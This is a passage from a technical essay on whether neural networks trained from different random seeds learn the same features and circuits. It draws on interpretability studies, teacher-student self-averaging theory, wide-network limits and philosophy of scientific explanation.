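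Researchers even disagree about which family of circuits these networks learn. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six objects, and explained them using subgroups of the group of rearrangements instead of matrices. Both teams studied the same kind of network on the same task, so some of the apparent variety of circuits may come from how the researchers explained them.

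McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, the pizza and the different frequencies are all versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Since 113 is prime, it has no such divisors, but a wave of frequency $k$ does something approximately similar. A neuron tuned to that wave is active on numbers near its crests, which narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it to different sets, and only the correct answer is in every set. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needs to grow only like the logarithm of $p$, and their experiments, including some with deeper networks, confirmed this.

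This regularity is real, and it explains why the networks need several frequencies and roughly how many. But the description leaves out everything that varies between networks, including which frequencies a given network uses and whether it will be unsure about numbers on opposite sides of the circle, as a pizza network is. Whether two runs have the same circuit therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. The shared algorithm is enough to explain how the networks add, but not to predict the errors of one network.

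### Brackets, verbs and backup circuits

A symmetry in modular addition leads us to expect separately trained networks to use different frequencies. Sharma and colleagues found a difference between their bracket networks that no such symmetry explains. These networks had two layers with one attention head each. To close a sequence such as "( [ { } ]" correctly, a network has to find the last bracket that is still open. In the usual solution, the second-layer head puts about 98% or more of its attention on that bracket. In a harder version of the task, blocking this one link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.97, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.01.

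One additional seed reached comparable accuracy with a specialized head in the first layer instead. Sharma and colleagues leave open how this solution works. It is not obvious that a first-layer head could do this, because the layer's input contains only the individual brackets and their positions, not which brackets are closed.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar result on a second task, in which four networks of the same design learned to match a verb to its subject in artificial sentences, with accuracies between 99.2% and 99.4%. When they blocked the second layer's link from the verb to the subject, three of the networks fell to chance. The fourth failed only when they blocked the link in both layers, because part of the information reached the verb through the first layer. An intervention designed on any of the first three networks would therefore not have worked on the fourth, and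 this difference could not be seen from their accuracy.

He and colleagues observed this kind of difference in a larger model, GPT-2, where models trained with different seeds needed either two or three heads for the same task. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) points out that such comparisons must account for "backup" circuits, which transformers can have and which become active only when the main circuit fails. Two runs could contain the same two circuits but differ in which one is the backup, and a researcher who looked only at the main circuit would find nothing in common. The paper compares heads by their attention scores, which record how strongly each token attends to each other token. These scores mean the same thing in every run, even though the runs' internal coordinates are unrelated.

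### How much depends on small models

The evidence on seeds thins out quickly as models grow:

| Level of comparison | What agrees across seeds | What differs | Largest model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1% to 5% of neurons | the rest | GPT-2 with 355 million parameters |
| Information in the layers | how much a probe can read | not measured | 410 million |
| Timing | when 1-back heads appear | state changes in the largest models | 410 million |
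| Place of an attention head | roughly, the depth | the exact layer | 410 million |
| Size of a circuit | the relation between its parts | the number of heads | GPT-2 with 124 million |
| Modular addition | the family of circuits | the frequencies, sometimes the method | networks of one or a few layers |

The complete circuits come from the smallest networks. The bracket network whose seeds used different layers has about 135,000 parameters and only one head per layer, so it has few ways to do its task. A large model can contain several solutions at once, as did some of the networks that learned both the clock and pizza algorithms. Separate runs of a large model might agree more, because each contains most of the possible circuits, or less, because there are more ways to combine them.

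Measurements at different sizes do not settle this. In Fehlauer's comparison, predictions converged late in training mainly in the larger models, and Trott found that the curves for the development of 1-back heads were more similar the larger the models were. But the 410-million-parameter runs of van der Wal and colleagues were the least regular in their collection and the only ones with outliers. Models of this size are small by current standards. Madaan and colleagues trained ten language models with seven billion parameters from different seeds in 2024, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the checkpoints from those runs are not publicly available.

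## What statistical theories of feature learning say about seeds

Training hundreds of large language models that differ only in seed is too expensive, so experiments can't show how the differences between runs change as models grow. Theories of simplified networks can predict this by identifying which quantities become the same in every run as a network grows and which stay random at any size.

### Learning from another network

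In the teacher-student model, a network called the student learns to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. The model is useful for studying seeds because the theorist knows exactly which features there are to learn: they are the teacher's hidden neurons, or units. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks in the teacher-student setup*, give both networks a single layer of hidden units. The input $x$ is a list of $N$ independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the teacher's output is

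$$y = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^*\, g\!\left(\frac{w_m^*\cdot x}{\sqrt N}\right) + \sigma\zeta.$$

Here $w_m^*$ is the list of incoming weights of teacher unit $m$, $v_m^*$ is the strength of its contribution, $g$ is a nonlinear function and $\sigma\zeta$ is random noise. The student has the same form, with $K$ units whose incoming weights are $w_1,\dots,w_K$. Training uses each example only once.

The student's error is half the mean squared difference between its output and the teacher's noiseless output, averaged over all possible inputs. It seems to depend on every weight. But the input affects the outputs only through the sums $w_k\cdot x/\sqrt N$ and $w_m^*\cdot x/\sqrt N$. As Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) explain in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, these sums are normally distributed with mean zero, so their covariances determine their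 whole distribution. The covariances are

$$Q_{ik} = \frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{N}, \qquad R_{in} = \frac{w_i\cdot w_n^*}{N}, \qquad T_{nm} = \frac{w_n^*\cdot w_m^*}{N}.$$

$R$ measures how similar each student unit is to each teacher unit. $Q$ and $T$ do the same within the student and within the teacher. These overlaps and the output strengths determine the error. For example, if each network has one linear unit with output strength 1, the error is $(Q-2R+T)/2$. If $Q = T = 1$, the error is $1-R$, which falls to zero as the student's unit aligns with the teacher's.

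The overlaps are the order parameters of this model. A student with two units and 784 inputs has 1,568 incoming weights, but if the teacher also has two units, ten overlaps are enough to calculate the error.

### Why the overlaps agree between runs

Each training step changes an overlap by an amount of order $1/N$. Part of the change is predictable, and part depends on the random example. Over $tN$ steps, the predictable parts add up to order $t$, while the random parts largely cancel and add up to only about $\sqrt{tN}/N = \sqrt{t/N}$. In a large network, the overlaps should therefore follow the same smooth curve in every run.

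Physicists relied on this argument without a proof until Reents and Urbanczik (1998) supplied one in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*. Let $\mathcal Q$ stand for the whole list of overlaps, and let time $t$ be the number of steps divided by $N$. The deterministic curve solves an equation $d\mathcal Q/dt = G(\mathcal Q)$. The theorem has three conditions:

- $G$ must not change abruptly near the curve, so that $|G(\mathcal Q_1)-G(\mathcal Q_0)| < C\,|\mathcal Q_1-\mathcal Q_0|$ for some constant $C$.
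- As $N$ grows, the starting overlaps must approach fixed values, and the average change per step must approach the change that $G$ prescribes.
- The changes must not grow too fast with the overlaps. If $F/N$ is the change in one step, its mean square must satisfy $\langle|F|^2\rangle < C^2(|\mathcal Q|+1)^2$.

Under these conditions, the mean squared distance between a run's overlaps and the deterministic curve after $\mu$ steps is at most

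$$4\left(\frac1N + l^2 + h^2\right)e^{4A\mu/N}.$$

Here $l$ bounds the error in the starting overlaps, $h$ bounds the error in the average step, and $A$ is a constant. Both $l$ and $h$ vanish as $N$ grows. At any fixed time $t=\mu/N$ the expression tends to zero, so the overlaps self-average.

According to Reents and Urbanczik, the conditions hold for standard multilayer networks with Gaussian inputs, provided the starting weights are not zero. Goldt and colleagues proved a similar bound of order $1/\sqrt N$ on the average distance for networks with both layers trained. In their simulations, a single run with 784 inputs already followed the deterministic curve closely.

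Reents and Urbanczik give two examples of what can go wrong when a condition fails. In the first, the steps grow too fast with the length of the weight vector. Almost every run still follows the deterministic curve, but in a few runs a large first step sets off explosive growth. These runs make the mean diverge, so the overlaps do not self-average.

The other example is a perceptron that starts with all its weights at zero, where $G$ changes abruptly. Half of the training examples are random, and the other half are a tiny multiple of the teacher's weight vector. If the first example is one of these multiples, the student's weights point exactly in the teacher's direction after one step, and it makes no more errors. Otherwise it improves only gradually. Runs therefore split into two equal groups at any $N$, depending on the first example. Reents and Urbanczik admit that the setup is contrived,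 but it shows that a large network can remain sensitive to a single early event.

### Which unit learns which feature

When a student has several units, its error usually stops falling for a while during training. When Goldt and colleagues fixed the output strengths at 1, the error fell at first and then stayed nearly constant for a long time. During this plateau, every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. Then the student units specialize, each aligning with a single teacher unit, and the error drops sharply.

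Symmetry between units causes the plateau. If two student units have the same overlaps, the average training step changes them in the same way. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break this symmetry when the teacher's units resemble one another. Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the network's output, has no plateau at low learning rates.

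Random starting weights are never exactly symmetric. With $N$ inputs, the overlap between two unrelated weight vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.036 for 784 inputs and 0.001 for a million. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) describes how these overlaps stay negligible at first while the lengths of the weight vectors adjust. Learning then reaches a plateau, and the student starts to resemble the teacher only when it escapes. According to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), the student escapes because small initial asymmetries grow exponentially, so the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the initial asymmetry.

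A short calculation shows what this means for seeds. Let $\delta_0 = z/\sqrt N$ be the initial asymmetry, where $z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve, and let it grow as $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$. It reaches a size of order 1 at the time

$$t_{\text{esc}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\ln N}{2} - \ln|z|\right).$$

An asymmetry of 0.036 has to double about five times, and one of 0.001 ten times, so the plateau gets longer only slowly as $N$ grows. The random term $\ln|z|$ does not depend on $N$, and its standard deviation is 1.11, or 1.6 doubling times. Some runs therefore leave the plateau noticeably earlier than others, however large the network is. The error can be almost the same in all runs before and after the drop but differ greatly between runs during it.

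This is consistent with the theorem, which holds for a fixed time as $N$ grows. At any fixed time, a large enough student is still on the plateau. Escaping takes time proportional to $\ln N$. Over that time, the factor $e^{4A\mu/N}$ grows like a power of $N$ and can cancel the decrease of $1/N$.

The sign of the asymmetry determines which unit learns which feature. With two student units and two teacher units, student unit 1 aligns with teacher unit 1 in half of the runs and with teacher unit 2 in the others. If the teacher's units are perpendicular and have length $\sqrt N$, the final value of $R_{11}$ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Its relative variance is therefore 1 at every $N$, so it doesn't self-average, although the final error does. This difference between runs is due only to symmetry, like the sign of a cooled magnet's magnetization, and renumbering the units removes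 it.

The teacher-student model is thus an example of universality. Without noise, a student with sigmoid-shaped $g$ and at least as many units as the teacher eventually reproduces the teacher perfectly. Every run learns all the features, though on different units. Spare units make the assignment more varied. Goldt and colleagues found that when a student with three units learned from a noisy teacher with two, two student units each matched a teacher unit and the third shut down. With five student units, some pairs canceled each other out. Students with ReLU units instead spread each teacher unit over several of their own, so matching units one to one would miss features the student has learned.

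Runs can also reach equal errors without finding the best possible weights. For linear and ReLU students that train both layers, Goldt and colleagues found better solutions where training would stay if it started there, but training from small random weights did not reach them. This supports kh's view that finding the best weights is not why runs agree.

### Two limits of wide networks

In these theorems the number of inputs grows while the number of hidden units stays fixed. Other theories let the width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, go to infinity. From here on, $N$ is the width. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) compare the infinite-width limit to the limit of a very large physical system, in which fluctuations vanish. What wide networks share across seeds depends on whether training changes their features.

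If the output is scaled so that each weight hardly moves, the features remain as they were at the start. Training is then governed by the tangent kernel

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

which measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In an infinitely wide network this kernel is the same for every seed and stays constant during training. The runs still start from different random functions. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks*, subtract the starting function, after which all infinitely wide runs make the same predictions. But the agreement has little to do with learned features, because these networks, unlike ordinary ones, have none.

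Another way of scaling the output lets features change even at infinite width. Bordelon and Pehlevan write it as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi\big(h_i(x)\big),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the total input to neuron $i$, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, $a_i$ is the neuron's output weight and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the features change. In the infinite limit, each neuron behaves like an independent draw from one probability distribution. This distribution changes during training, but in the same way in every run. Neuron 17 in one run has nothing to do with neuron 17 in another, yet the same share of neurons responds to wheels in both.

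The network's order parameters are averages over its neurons, such as the kernel

$$\Phi(x,x') = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi\big(h_i(x)\big)\,\phi\big(h_i(x')\big).$$

Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated how much such averages vary between random starts at finite width $N$. To leading order, the variance is proportional to $1/N$, so a network must be four times as wide to halve the spread. Simulations of 1,000 two-layer networks confirmed this scaling, but the networks were trained on only one example. In a simple model with $P$ examples, the variance of the predictions grows like $P/N$, and the approximation fails once $P$ is comparable to $N$. In deep networks, variation also accumulates from layer to layer. Stronger feature learning reduced the final variance of the predictions in two-layer networks.

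Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with eight runs at each width, and the results only partly matched the theory. After the same amount of training, wider networks' predictions varied more between runs, because wider networks learn faster. They consistently varied less when networks were compared at the same training accuracy, calculated from the averaged outputs of the runs. Comparisons between widths should therefore match networks by how much they have learned rather than by the number of training steps. The theory is derived using physicists' methods and has not been rigorously proved. It also may not apply to language models, which have layers thousands of neurons wide and train on billions of tokens.

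### Activations that agree up to a rotation

The law of large numbers also explains why comparisons of whole layers find more agreement than comparisons of single neurons. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument. If the neurons of a first layer are independent draws from one distribution, the dot product of the layer's activations for any two inputs is an average over many neurons, so it is nearly the same in every run. CKA compares tables of these dot products. Two sets of activation vectors with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The activations from two runs of a wide network should therefore agree after a rotation or reflection, even though their neurons are different samples.

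For deeper layers, Guth and colleagues assume that each layer's weights rotate to compensate for the previous layer's rotation. They prove that networks built this way all compute the same function in the limit of infinite width. Whether gradient descent produces such networks is an open problem.

Reordering neurons aligns two runs much less effectively than a rotation does. It requires a close partner for every neuron, so the samples have to fill the space of possible weight vectors densely. In a ten-dimensional space, halving the typical distance to the nearest partner takes about 1,000 times as many neurons. A rotation only has to match the averages, and the rate in the theorem does not depend on the number of inputs. The difficulty of matching individual neurons fits with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that only 1% to 5% of GPT-2's neurons have a counterpart in other runs.

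The guaranteed rate can still be very slow. It depends on how the variance of the activations is spread over their main directions. If the variance along the $m$-th direction falls as $m^{-\alpha}$, the mean squared error after rotation falls at least as fast as

$$N^{-\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha-1}{2(2\alpha-1)}.$$

For $\alpha=2$ the exponent is 1/6, so halving the error bound requires a network 64 times as wide. Guth and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ close to 1 in trained networks. At that value the exponent is nearly zero, so the bound barely shrinks as width grows.

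Guth and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They trained image classifiers whose widths varied by a factor of 64, and after rotation the activations at each layer approached a common limit as width increased. For one type of network with built-in spatial filters, they estimated the covariances of the trained weights and drew new random weights with the same covariances. With enough width, the resulting networks classified CIFAR-10 images about as well as trained ones. In these networks, the learned features are the main directions of the weight distribution rather than individual neurons. Guth and colleagues consider the assumption of normally distributed weights too strong for harder tasks at practical widths.

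The strongest directions also converge first, and more of the weaker ones agree across runs in wider networks. The error after rotation can therefore be small even when runs differ greatly in rare features, which contribute little variance. Language models also seem far from the limit in which all runs compute the same function, given how much Kim and colleagues gained from ensembling them.

### Common features and rare ones

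Suppose each neuron in a layer independently specializes on one feature, with probability $p$ for a particular feature. In a layer of $N$ neurons, the number that specialize on this feature has mean $Np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. With $p=0.1$ and 1,000 neurons, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 9.5, or 9.5% of the mean. With 100,000 neurons, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 0.95% of the mean. The count therefore self-averages, as the wide-network theories predict.

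Now suppose that a feature attracts only one neuron on average, whatever the width, so that $p=1/N$. The probability that no neuron chooses it is

$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)^N \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

About 37% of runs miss this feature at every width, so its presence never self-averages. The following table gives the probability that a run misses a feature:

| Share of neurons that choose the feature | 1,000 neurons | 10,000 neurons | 100,000 neurons |
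|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| one neuron on average at any width | 37% | 37% | 37% |

As a layer gets wider, any feature with a fixed share eventually appears in nearly every run. Wider layers also learn rarer features, however, so the fraction that two runs have in common need not grow. If the share of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, a layer of 1,000 neurons learns about 43 different features, of which a second run learns about 25. With 100,000 neurons, the numbers are about 436 and 255. The fraction in common is about 58% in both cases and approaches $2-\sqrt2$, or about 59%, in the limit. The number of features a run learns is nonetheless self-averaging, with its relative spread falling from about 10% at 1,000 neurons to 3% at 100,000.

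These figures assume that neurons learn features independently, but training can push them toward different features. In the teacher-student model with four teacher units and four student units, independent learning would cover all four features in only $4!/4^4$, or 9%, of runs, whereas gradient descent eventually covers them in every run. Once one unit has learned a feature, the remaining error favors the features that are still missing. According to theoretical work cited by Guth and colleagues, neurons in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer stay independent for any fixed training time, but probably not if training continues indefinitely. The example may therefore overstate how many features a run misses after long training. Multi-view theory describes the opposite case, in which too little error remains for the network to learn a second feature.

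### Small changes at the start of training

The teacher-student model predicts that a tiny difference at the start can decide which unit learns which feature, and that the same difference has little effect after the units have specialized. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested something similar in real networks. They copied an image classifier at some point during training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and finished training both with the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier between the final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

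$$\max_{0<a<1}\Big[\mathcal L\big(a\theta+(1-a)\theta'\big) - a\,\mathcal L(\theta) - (1-a)\,\mathcal L(\theta')\Big],$$

which is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between them, compared with a weighted average of their own losses.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. After 0.5% of training, changes of the same size had a much smaller effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

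This timing fits the prediction, but the way the differences grow does not. On a plateau, a small asymmetry grows exponentially, and a smaller one takes longer to reach the same size. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the two copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the curves were almost the same for every size of perturbation. Real training may therefore amplify early differences by another mechanism.

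Reordering neurons did not lower the barriers, and Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies had learned different functions. This evidence is limited because networks with similar representations can also differ by a rotation that no reordering can undo. Their comparison of representations using a version of CKA, which ignores rotations, is more convincing. Earlier and larger changes led to less similar representations, and averaging two copies' outputs generally helped more when their representations differed more.

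A wider, shallower network with about as many weights was more stable, as the wide-network theories would suggest, although the change in depth may also have contributed. Adding a slower initial increase in the learning rate reduced the barriers further but did not remove them.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varies the overall size of the starting weights, not the seed, so its evidence that the starting point often has no lasting effect does not extend to seeds. For each size, the researchers trained ten image classifiers with different seeds and averaged their test accuracy. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, the averages differed by up to 26.5 percentage points between sizes, even though the networks fitted nearly all the training data. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 hardly changed this. The difference was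 about 4 points with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and zero with a well-tuned standard recipe.

Each figure is an average over seeds, so a difference of zero is compatible with every seed producing different features. The two studies even suggest that the same training choices can make accuracy depend less on the size of the starting weights while making the final weights depend more on small perturbations. Das and colleagues found that Adam, higher learning rates, smaller batches and, when the learning rate was high enough, a penalty on large weights all reduced the effect of the initial size. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and a penalty on large weights made training more sensitive to small perturbations, while larger batches and a slower rise in the learning rate made it less sensitive.

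## Whether universal features would open learned structure to statistical theory

Weaver thought that statistics fails for organized systems, in which the particular arrangement of the parts matters. But if the same arrangement occurs every time, as with a row of billiard balls that somebody sets up every evening, one can predict it. Applied to neural networks, this idea becomes an argument in five steps:

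1. Statistical theory predicts what is typical of an ensemble.
2. If features are universal, almost every run of a training recipe has them.
3. So the organized structure of a trained network is typical.
4. One can derive what is typical by averaging over the ensemble.
5. So the organized structure of trained networks is open to statistical theory.

If the argument works, researchers could calculate what a network contains instead of analyzing each one separately. The averaging step is the weakest, but the others have problems too.

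### Predicting what varies

Statistical theories can predict how a quantity is distributed, as well as its typical value. The overlaps in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass vary from sample to sample at any size, yet physicists have calculated their variance. A theory of training might similarly predict that 30% of runs learn a certain circuit. Somebody who trains 100 networks could then expect 30 of them to have it, give or take five.

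This objection supports the argument's conclusion, because it implies that learned structure could be open to statistical theory even if features were not universal. Universality has the narrower role of determining how much a prediction about the ensemble reveals about one particular network.

### How much of the structure is universal

The evidence for universal features is better for coarse descriptions than for fine ones. Peng and colleagues retrained their dictionaries for Google's embedding model with new dictionary seeds. The share of latents with a match in the retrained dictionary was 91.8% with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096, and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest dictionary also had twice as many latents active at a time, which may explain part of the drop.

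The number of persistent directions at each dictionary size in this experiment hardly changed with the seed. Peng and colleagues counted a direction as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. The original dictionary with 4,096 latents had 2,974 persistent directions, and the retrained one had 2,979. The small dictionaries had 303 and 293, and the large ones had 15,881 and 15,998. Two seeds are too few to establish self-averaging, and the language model was the same throughout. But the counts suggest that a theory might predict how many directions persist even if it could not list all the latents a dictionary will contain.

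McCann proposes a weaker form of the universality hypothesis that Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020, in which features and circuits are universal only up to a rotation. Statistics of the activations should then agree between runs after alignment, while statistics of the weights should not. Steering vectors and other tools that work on activations should also transfer better between runs than tools that disable individual components. If this is right, a theory can predict only what a rotation leaves unchanged, such as the angle between two features, and not which direction stands for fur in a given network.

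A similar limit would apply to sparse autoencoders if Gerasimov and colleagues are right that dictionaries often have different axes within a shared region. A theory could then predict the region but not the latents.

Even if every feature were nearly universal, the structure as a whole might not be. Suppose that a network can learn 1,000 features and that a run learns each one independently with a probability of 99.9%. Only about 37% of runs would learn all of them. With 10,000 features, only about one run in 22,000 would learn them all, and the average run would lack ten. Two runs could also have the same features but connect them differently. A list of features would leave out this difference, even though the way features work together is what makes the structure organized in Weaver's sense.

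### A thousand identical clocks

Suppose that a factory makes identical mechanical clocks. Every property of their construction is then typical, with a relative variance of zero. Averaging over a thousand of these clocks gives an accurate description of one clock, with the right number of teeth on every wheel, but it doesn't explain how the clock works. For that, one has to see, for example, that the gears turn the minute hand twelve times for each turn of the hour hand, and opening one clock is enough to find this out.

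A defender of averaging might reply that statistics also deals with correlations between parts. So let the clocks run, set them to random times and record where the hands point. If the hour hand is at an angle $\theta$ from twelve o'clock, the minute hand is at $12\theta$. The tips of the hands are at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(\cos 12\theta, \sin 12\theta)$, apart from the hands' lengths. The average product of a coordinate of one tip and a coordinate of the other is zero in every case, for instance

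$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\cos\theta\,\cos 12\theta\,d\theta = 0.$$

The two hands are therefore uncorrelated, although the hour hand's position exactly determines the minute hand's. Someone who suspects a ratio of 12 to 1 can confirm it by calculating $\cos 12\theta$ from the hour hand's angle $\theta$ and comparing the result with the cosine of the minute hand's angle. But they have to think of that quantity first, because it can't be found from the simple correlations.

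The clocks also agree for a different reason than two bottles of gas do. The pressure is the same in both bottles because the erratic contributions of many molecules average out. The clocks are alike because the factory made them to one plan, and they would be just as alike with ten parts as with ten thousand. The relative variance is practically zero in both cases, so we can't use it alone to distinguish the two explanations. We can distinguish them by changing the number of parts, because averaging out works better with more parts.

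A feature may appear in every run because each of many neurons had a small chance of learning it, so that some neuron almost always did, or because the data left the network hardly any alternative. Even in the first case, a neuron's chance of learning the feature must depend on what the runs share: the data, the architecture and the optimizer. Agreement between seeds points to these as the common cause but does not show how much each contributes.

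The step about averaging is easier to defend if it means a calculation rather than a survey of finished networks. In the teacher-student model, theorists calculate how the overlaps change in an average training step, and the resulting equations explain why the student's units specialize. But they can do this only because they have specified the inputs, the teacher, the architecture and the learning rule. The explanation comes from those specifications, and averaging is a way of working out what follows from them, much as one could derive the clocks' 12-to-1 ratio from the factory's plans.

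This calculation also needs the probability of each outcome. For a physical system in equilibrium, the free energies of the states give that probability. Huang and Deng caution that this may not work for training, because the noise in gradient descent is stronger in some directions than in others and depends on the current weights. The trained networks therefore need not follow any equilibrium distribution.

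The note *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* illustrates the difficulty with two craters on a plain, one of which has a valley leading into it. The craters can look the same around their deepest points, but the one with the valley collects water from a much larger area. It stands for a structure that training can build in small steps, each useful in itself. If kh is right that most learned structures can be built this way, researchers cannot usefully infer their probabilities from the finished networks and have to study how training reaches them.

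### Deriving a circle from text

The months of the year tend to lie on a circle in language models' activation space. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from a property of the training text, without averaging over runs.

Their theory concerns word embedding models, simple models that give each word a vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur together. An earlier result shows that such a model learns the strongest components of the table

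$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. January and March then have the same entry as June and August, and December is as close to January as January is to February. Moving every month forward by one leaves the table unchanged. It is a standard result that the components of such a table are waves, and that they come in pairs of a cosine and a sine with equal strength. Let $x_i$ be the date of month $i$ on a scale from $-1$ to $1$ that covers the year. The month's vector is then proportional to

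$$\big(a_1\cos\pi x_i,\ a_1\sin\pi x_i,\ a_2\cos 2\pi x_i,\ a_2\sin 2\pi x_i,\ \dots\big).$$

The first two entries put the months on a circle. The later entries bend it into further dimensions, but less strongly.

How much less depends on how quickly the entries fall as months get further apart. In real text the fall is roughly exponential. With $\sigma$ for its range, the theory gives

$$a_n^2 \propto \frac{1}{1+\pi^2 n^2\sigma^2}.$$

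For $\sigma = 1$ (six months), the first pair of waves has 3.7 times the variance of the second. With many evenly spaced dates, the first pair accounts for about 59% of the total variance, so the circle is the most visible part of the arrangement.

The same approach works for other concepts, such as historical years. Because years do not wrap around, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The months still formed a circle when they removed every sentence containing two month names. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the time of year. The word "snow", for example, presumably still links December to January.

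The derivation also indicates that a seed could change the axes along which a network represents the circle. Because the cosine and the sine in a pair are equally strong, any rotation of the two axes within their plane describes the circle just as well. The theory therefore predicts a plane and a circle in it, but no preferred axes, so two sparse autoencoders could describe the same circle with different latents.

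The proof covers only word embeddings, so the support for language models is the observed match. The theory also explains where the months lie, but not how a model uses the circle to work out which month comes five months after November.

### Which variables to calculate

A model of the data is of little use unless theorists also know which quantities to calculate from it. They need a closed set of variables, meaning one whose present values determine how those values will change. In the teacher-student model, the overlaps form such a set in the limit of many inputs. The error alone doesn't determine how it will change, because two students can have practically the same error on the plateau but leave the plateau at different times.

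Simon Pepin Lehalleur raised this problem in his reply to kh's note. He argues that people easily discover the relevant variables of ordinary physical systems by handling and observing them. We can observe a network only through mathematical tools, so its relevant variables are much harder to guess. The loss is clearly one, but he thinks there must be others if networks are statistical systems at all, since learning would otherwise be far more chaotic and unpredictable. He expects to find them in the geometry of the loss around the weights.

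A theory that averages over the right ensemble can still make wrong predictions if it leaves out a variable. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) studies two-layer networks that learn sparse parity, a task where the answer depends only on whether an even or odd number of a few relevant inputs are switched on. The training method adds noise at every step so that the finished networks are samples from a known probability distribution, which makes the ensemble unusually easy to study.

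The first version of the theory predicted a mechanism by which feature learning starts but substantially underestimated how much it improves performance on new data. A small proposed correction gives the weights for each input coordinate their own adjustable variance, so the theory can describe a network that has come to rely on some inputs more than others. Which inputs matter is part of how the network is organized, and the theorists had to recognize that the average should include this information.

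### Does agreement imply a simple theory?

Simon and colleagues are optimistic that universality would help theory. They argue that if many systems behave alike, the behavior should depend mainly on what the systems have in common, and should therefore have a simpler description than any single system. They compare this to physics, where most details of a material stop mattering at larger scales, and to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions to similar problems.

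This is also an argument from common causes, so the clocks do not refute it, but they show that agreement alone does not guarantee simplicity. A thousand identical clocks share everything, so a description of what they share is as long as a description of one clock. The inference is stronger if the systems differ in many ways. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share little more than a regular oscillation and a device that counts it, and this shared mechanism is much simpler than either timepiece.

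Runs that differ only in seed share an architecture and training text, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a simple theory than agreement between networks of different designs. Simon and colleagues cite two image generators with quite different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The details of either design evidently matter little for this result, although the networks may still depend on everything in their training images.

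Structure that all runs share can also be complicated. Large language models presumably all learn the capitals of most countries. This knowledge would be universal and predictable from the training text, but no theory will describe the list of capitals much more briefly than the list itself does.

In a closely related debate in the philosophy of science, Batterman and Rice (2014) deny in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a simplified model explains a real system just because they share certain properties. One of their examples is a crude model of a fluid, in which particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid. The model reproduces the way a fluid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower toward the walls. It shares a few properties with the real fluid, such as local interactions and certain symmetries.

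Batterman and Rice want an explanation to show why these properties are necessary, why all other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share the properties. For the fluid, they use a mathematical procedure that repeatedly replaces small groups of parts with their average. Systems that reach the same description after many repetitions behave alike on a large scale, whatever their details.

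The philosopher Marc Lange objected that this demands too much. According to *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, which defends Batterman and Rice, he holds that an explanation by a symmetry is complete even if it doesn't explain why the symmetry exists. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that the averaging procedure alone cannot answer the three questions and that a model can explain without answering them.

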